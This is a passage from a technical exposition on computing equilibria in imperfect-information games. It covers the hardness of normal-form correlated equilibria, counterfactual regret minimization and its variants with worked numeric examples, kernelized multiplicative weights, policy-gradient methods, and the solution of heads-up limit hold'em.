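combinations of plans, which is no more than 1 + N(N − 1) for a tree with N endings. In Kuhn poker with thirteen cards, dᵢ is 26 for both players, so the limit is 1,405. The reduced normal form has about 107 trillion combinations.

Cheval and colleagues also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the equilibrium may use at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) combinations. Their proof starts with a two-player payoff table for which finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is hard. A coin flip that both players see decides whether they play this game or a second one. In the second game, each player picks one of m labels, and player 1 tries to match player 2's choice while player 2 tries to avoid a match.

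In the matching game, neither player's recommendation may give any clue about the other's label, so the mediator needs at least m² combinations. The proof chooses m so that the limit is barely above this number. If the hard game has five actions per player, m is 1,024 and the limit is 1,028². The mediator can therefore barely correlate the recommendations for the hard game, and the two players' separate distributions of recommendations in that game form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

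This hardness result depends on the limit on how many combinations the mediator may use. The problem might be easier if the mediator could use more, so a polynomial-time algorithm for finding some normal-form correlated equilibrium remains possible. However, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any normal-form correlated equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold. In earlier work, Cheval and colleagues showed that this decision problem is PSPACE-hard, and Florian Horn later strengthened the result to EXPTIME-hard.

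## Minimizing regret at each information set

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) computes an equilibrium through repeated self-play. After each round, it shifts the probabilities at every information set toward the actions that would have earned more. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method, which became the standard way to solve large two-player zero-sum games. Like Cao and Dang's local test, CFR replaces a player's nonconvex problem with a separate linear problem at each information set.

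### Regret and counterfactual value

A player's regret after T rounds is the amount by which the best single strategy would have beaten the player's actual earnings, given what the others did:

Rᵢ = max Σₜ [uᵢ(β′ᵢ, βᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(βᵗ)], with the maximum over all strategies β′ᵢ

Here βᵗ is the strategy profile in round t. An algorithm minimizes regret if Rᵢ/T goes to zero no matter how the other players play. CFR keeps one number for each action at each information set, because keeping a separate regret for every plan would again require an exponentially large table.

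The counterfactual value Q(I, c) of action c at player i's information set I is the expected payoff from taking c and then following the current strategy, multiplied by the probability that chance and the other players make the moves needed to reach I. This weight omits the probability of player i's own earlier moves. The backward calculation for a best response uses the same weights but assumes that player i makes the best later moves instead of following the current strategy.

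Let v(I) be the average of Q(I, c) under the player's current probabilities at I. The regret for c in one round is Q(I, c) − v(I), and R(I, c) is its total over all rounds so far. Regret matching then sets the next probabilities in proportion to the positive totals:

β_I(c) = R⁺(I, c) / Σ_d R⁺(I, d)

R⁺ is R if R is positive and zero otherwise. If no total is positive, the player chooses all actions with equal probability.

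Each round takes a forward pass through the tree to compute the probabilities of reaching each point and a backward pass to compute the values, so the time per round is proportional to the size of the tree.

### Updates in the example game

Suppose r = 5/8 and y = 3/4 in the current round, and player 1's total regrets at the later decision are 12/32 for a and 4/32 for b. Player 1 therefore chooses b with probability z = 1/4. The counterfactual values are 2r = 40/32 for a and 4ry = 60/32 for b, and their average, weighted by the current probabilities, is 45/32.

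| Action | Old total | Counterfactual value | Regret this round | New total | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12/32 | 40/32 | −5/32 | 7/32 | 7/26 |
| b | 4/32 | 60/32 | 15/32 | 19/32 | 19/26 |

The probability of b rises from 0.25 to about 0.73. The calculation doesn't contain x, so the update is the same even if player 1 always opens with B and never reaches this decision.

This lets CFR move player 1 away from playing B and a against R and Y, even though neither of player 1's agents can gain by changing its move alone. If player 2 keeps choosing R and player 3 keeps choosing Y, play develops as follows.

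| Round | x | z | Player 1's payoff | Total regret for A | Total regret for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the first round, b has a regret of 2 although play doesn't reach it. Player 1 therefore switches to b, which makes A worth 4, and A's regret starts to rise. From the fifth round on, player 1 plays A and b, the best response.

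### Why local regrets bound the total

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets:

Rᵢ ≤ Σ_I max_c R⁺(I, c)

The sequence form gives a short proof. Let w′ be the realization plan of any alternative strategy, and let G(σ) again be the weighted payoff of the endings with player i's sequence σ. In any one round,

Q(I, c) = G(σ_I c) + Σ_J v(J)

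where the sum runs over the player's next information sets J after c. Now multiply each action's regret, Q(I, c) − v(I), by w′(σ_I c) and add up the results over the whole tree. The G terms give the payoff of the alternative strategy. Each later value v(J) appears with weight w′(σ_J) from the action that leads to J, and with weight −w′(σ_J) from the regrets at J itself, so it cancels. Only the values at the player's first information sets remain, and they give the payoff of the current strategy. Endings without any move by the player add the same amount to both payoffs. Therefore

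uᵢ(alternative) − uᵢ(current) = Σ_I Σ_c w′(σ_I c)[Q(I, c) − v(I)]

Since w′ is the same in every round, summing over the rounds replaces each bracket with R(I, c). The weights at an information set sum to at most 1, so the set contributes at most its largest positive regret.

In the example, switching from B and a to A and b raises player 1's payoff from 3 to 4. This gain of 1 is the sum of the regrets, −1 for A and 2 for b. After five rounds, player 1 has earned 17.5 and could have earned 20. The difference of 2.5 equals the sum of the positive local regrets, 0.5 and 2.

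The proof uses perfect recall, which gives each information set a single sequence σ_I. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) notes that the bound can fail without perfect recall and includes a game where CFR would have high regret.

Regret matching keeps each local regret small. Because the probabilities are proportional to the positive totals, multiplying each positive total by the action's new regret gives products that add up to zero. The sum of the squared positive totals can therefore grow in each round only by the squares of the new regrets. If Δ is the range of the player's payoffs and no information set has more than A actions, each local total is at most Δ√(AT). With k information sets, the average regret satisfies

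Rᵢ/T ≤ Δk√A / √T

For a Kuhn poker player, Δ = 4, k = 6 and A = 2, so the bound guarantees an average regret below one cent after about 11.5 million rounds. The bound is usually very loose. Under it, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy can grow with the square of the number of information sets, but in Zinkevich and colleagues' poker experiments it grew about linearly.

### Averaging over rounds

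The guarantees for CFR apply to a player's average strategy over all rounds, and nonconvexity again matters in computing that average. Suppose player 1 uses (x, z) = (0, 0) in one round and (1, 1) in the next. Both are best responses when r = 5/8 and y = 3/4, but averaging each probability separately gives (1/2, 1/2), which is not a best response.

The correct average uses realization weights. The first strategy gives B a weight of 1, and the second gives A and Ab weights of 1. Their average gives B, A and Ab weights of 1/2 and Aa a weight of 0, so x = 1/2 and z = (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. This strategy earns 9/4 and is still a best response.

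CFR can compute the same average without storing whole realization plans. At each information set, it weights the probabilities from round t by wᵗ(σ_I), the probability that the player's own moves in that round lead to I:

β̄_I(c) = Σₜ wᵗ(σ_I)βᵗ_I(c) / Σₜ wᵗ(σ_I)

In the first round of this example, player 1 doesn't play A, so that round's value of z gets no weight.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. The players' payoffs cancel in every round, so their average regrets add up to player 1's best payoff against player 2's average strategy plus player 2's best payoff against player 1's. This sum is also the total that the two players could gain by deviating from the averages. As the regrets go to zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

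### Games that are not two-player zero-sum

In other games, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. No player can gain by choosing their own strategy before hearing the mediator's recommendation, but unlike in a correlated equilibrium, a player may gain by deviating after hearing it. To construct an approximate equilibrium of this kind from self-play, the mediator picks a past round at random and recommends that each player use their strategy from that round.

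Averaging each player's strategies separately may not give a Nash equilibrium. Suppose play in the example game alternates between two Nash equilibria, one with B, L and Y and the other with A, a, L and N. No player has any regret in either round. The separate averages are x = 1/2, z = 0, r = 0 and y = 1/2, which give player 1 a payoff of 5/4. Player 1 would get 3/2 by playing B, so these averages aren't a Nash equilibrium. They lose the correlation between player 1's opening move and player 3's reply.

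CFR sometimes comes close to an equilibrium in multiplayer games, although it isn't guaranteed to. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) cites a game in which CFR had found strategies that no player could improve on by more than 0.0045. On a version of that game without dominated actions, the paper's exact method took less than 2.5 seconds to find strategies that no player could improve on by more than about 10⁻¹⁷.

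Newer algorithms reduce regret faster in general-sum games too. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a 2026 result in which each player's total regret stays below a constant no matter how many rounds they play. This speeds up convergence to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which still need not be a Nash equilibrium.

### Faster versions of CFR

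The most influential variant, CFR+, replaces every negative total regret with zero. In the run against R and Y, A's total regret fell to −1 in the first round and took three more rounds to become positive. With CFR+, the total would be zero after the first round and 0.5 after the second, so player 1 would settle on A in the third round instead of the fifth.

In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) gave less weight to early rounds, when the strategies are still poor. One of their variants did better than CFR+ in every game they tested.

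Another common change is to update the players in turn, so that the second player responds to the first player's newest strategy. According to Li and Huang, this often makes the method ten to a hundred times faster, but nobody has fully explained why. A popular explanation is that the second player is in effect predicting the opponent's next move. Li and Huang tested this on a family of two-by-two games by giving another algorithm the same new information as a temporary prediction, without adding it to the stored regrets. That algorithm's error was typically about 29 times larger.

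Keeping an average requires a second copy of the strategy, so researchers would like the current strategy to converge. Regret matching doesn't guarantee this, and even the version in CFR+ fails to converge on some three-by-three payoff tables. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that the current strategies of a variant that rescales its regrets converge to a single Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum payoff table. The proof doesn't cover game trees.

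### First-order methods and the kernel method

First-order methods use gradients and work directly with realization plans. In a two-player zero-sum game, the gradient of player 1's payoff is the list of coefficients G(σ), which depend only on player 2's plan. A method can move each player's weights in the direction of that player's gradient, but the new weights may not satisfy the equations for a realization plan. Finding the nearest valid plan can require solving a quadratic program that takes a lot of computation.

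A better choice of distance makes this step easy. Let D(β_I, β_I°) be the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities at I, a measure of how much they differ. The new plan then maximizes

η Σ_σ G(σ)w(σ) − Σ_I w(σ_I)D(β_I, β_I°)

where η is the step size. This is closely related to the entropy formula used for logistic quantal response, and a backward calculation solves it. At the player's last information sets, the method multiplies the old probability of each action by e^(ηG) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then passes the average multiplier back to the previous decision.

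For player 1 in the example, suppose x = 2/3, z = 1/2, r = 5/8, y = 3/4 and η = 1. At the later decision, the multipliers are e^(5/4) ≈ 3.49 for a and e^(15/8) ≈ 6.52 for b, so the new z is about 0.65. The average of these two multipliers under the old probabilities is about 5.01. At the root, A's multiplier is e^(3/8) × 5.01 ≈ 7.28 and B's is e^(9/4) ≈ 9.49, so the new x is about 0.61.

Farina and colleagues' kernel method reaches the same result from the normal form. Multiplicative weights multiplies each plan's probability by e raised to η times the plan's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The old strategy gives B, Aa and Ab a probability of 1/3 each, and their payoffs are 9/4, 13/8 and 9/4. The new probabilities are therefore about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.39, which again gives x ≈ 0.61 and z ≈ 0.65.

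*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* sums the plans' weights without listing them, using a multiplier b(σ) for each sequence:

K(I) = Σ_c b(σ_I c) ∏_J K(J)

where the product runs over the information sets J that follow c. In the example, K is 3.49 + 6.52 ≈ 10.01 at the later decision. At the root it is 9.49 + 1.46 × 10.01 ≈ 24.05, the total weight of the three plans. The share of each term in K(I) is the probability of the corresponding action, so the method gets the exact behavioral strategy from one pass through the tree.

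This also extends the regret bounds of multiplicative weights to game trees. These bounds grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. For thirty parallel choices between two actions, the bound is about 3.2Δ√T, compared with 42Δ√T for the general CFR bound.

The excessive gap technique, a first-order method that smooths the players' best responses, has an error bound proportional to 1/T instead of 1/√T, but better bounds don't always mean faster solutions. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) explain that few poker competitors used the technique because it was harder to combine with sampling and with simplified games that have imperfect recall. They also cite *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* as evidence that the two approaches are more alike than different.

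### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods change behavioral probabilities directly, usually by training a neural network on complete plays of the game. In the example, the derivative of player 1's payoff with respect to z is

xr(4y − 2)

The derivative contains x, which counterfactual values leave out. When player 1 always opens with B, it is zero and z doesn't change, even if b is much better than a. This is the same nonconvexity that traps a small-step search near B and a.

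Leaving out x makes values harder to estimate from actual play, because a program must correct for how often its own moves lead to the decision. Dividing by a small probability can produce very large and unreliable estimates. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, keep the player's own probabilities in the calculation and deal with the trap in three ways:

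- Every information set keeps a positive probability of being reached.
- Probabilities at later decisions change faster than those at earlier ones.
- A penalty discourages extreme strategies.

In the example, player 1 would keep choosing A occasionally and could learn to prefer b before giving up on A. Liu and colleagues proved that, in two-player zero-sum games, at least one strategy pair produced during training is close to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty. They described this as the first such guarantee for a policy-gradient method. The result doesn't guarantee that the final strategies are close to equilibrium.

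Many researchers had avoided ordinary policy gradients in self-play because the strategies can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that much of these methods' bad reputation came from poor settings. They wrote programs to compute exact best responses for five games with millions of information sets, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. They then ran 7,000 training runs, which took over 345,000 processor hours.

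Neural-network methods based on CFR, the double oracle algorithm and fictitious play (which repeatedly computes best responses to the opponent's average strategy) did not outperform well-tuned policy gradients. The successful policy gradient methods limit how much a strategy changes at each step and reward it for staying random. The comparison covers only methods that train a neural network on sampled play, so it doesn't show that policy gradients beat CFR when a program can store a regret for every action.

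Policy gradients have also succeeded in games far too large for such a table. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for seven days on four GPUs to play Generals.io, a strategy game with a partly hidden map (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In Stratego, whose game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, the program Ataraxos combined self-play with search during the game. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Ataraxos's play as vastly superhuman.

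Match results don't show how much a best response could win against a program. A CFR-based poker program from 2009 lost less to a nearly optimal opponent than its 2008 predecessor did, but a best response could win about 65% more against it than against the predecessor.

### Solving limit hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Researchers measure a strategy's exploitability, the amount a best response would win beyond the value of the game, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

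| Year | Game | Method | Information sets | Exploitability | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em | Linear programming | 3.94 million | Solved exactly | – |
| 2007 | Simplified limit hold'em | CFR with sampled cards | 57.3 million | 2.2 in the simplified game | Under 14 days on four processors |
| 2015 | Full limit hold'em | CFR+ | 13.8 trillion | 0.986 | 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores |

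In the 2007 experiment, Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar cards together, which reduced the game from about 10¹⁸ states to 1.65 trillion. Each round sampled the cards and visited only 18,496 states. The low exploitability applies only within the simplified game. Another CFR-based program from the same university and year had an exploitability of about 298 in the full game.

Bowling and colleagues solved the full game, merging only hands that were identical by symmetry. They ran 1,579 rounds, each of which covered the entire tree and took about an hour, and used 900 core-years in total. A person who played a best response to the computed strategy for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not coming out ahead. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game essentially solved. They also proved that the dealer wins between 87.7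 and 89.7 units per hand with best play.

They used the current strategy instead of the average strategy that the theory requires, because the current strategy turned out to be less exploitable. This was safe because they computed the final strategy's exploitability directly.

According to *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015), storing the strategy and regrets as ordinary four-byte numbers would have required 262 terabytes. The team rounded and compressed them to about a thirteenth of their size, and the whole computation fit into 10.9 terabytes of disk space. Compression had therefore made a direct use of CFR possible ten years before *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) gave a memory requirement of 523 terabytes and called it physically impossible.

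### Memory, accuracy and current speed records

Linear programming and CFR use the same compact description of the game, but Bowling and colleagues report that efficient linear programming methods need memory proportional to the square of the number of information sets, while CFR's memory grows linearly. This difference in memory is the main reason CFR could handle a game with about 3.5 million times as many information sets as Rhode Island hold'em.

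Linear programming is better when accuracy matters more than the ability to handle large games. It finds an exact equilibrium, apart from rounding, while CFR only approaches one. Under CFR's basic bound, reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Limit hold'em is still the most notable full-sized game solved with CFR, and the records set in 2026 are for speed. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) expresses CFR as matrix operations. Its implementation ran up to 3,413 times faster on a graphics processor than the C++ program in OpenSpiel, a standard software library. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents a program that works out the sequence of operations in advance, which ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim's implementation on the same type of processor. It completed a round of CFR+ in 0.4 milliseconds on a part of no-limit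 hold'em that has 83,040 information sets.

GPU-CFR needs about 570 bytes for each node of the tree, so a tree with 100 million nodes would take about 57 gigabytes. Larger trees need sampling, simplification or a limit on how far ahead the program looks. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) limits how far ahead its program looks when re-solving during play. The program searches no-limit hold'em trees with more than a billion histories and uses a neural network to estimate the values where the search stops. Each iteration takes about 50 milliseconds, so the program can complete about 100 in five seconds.
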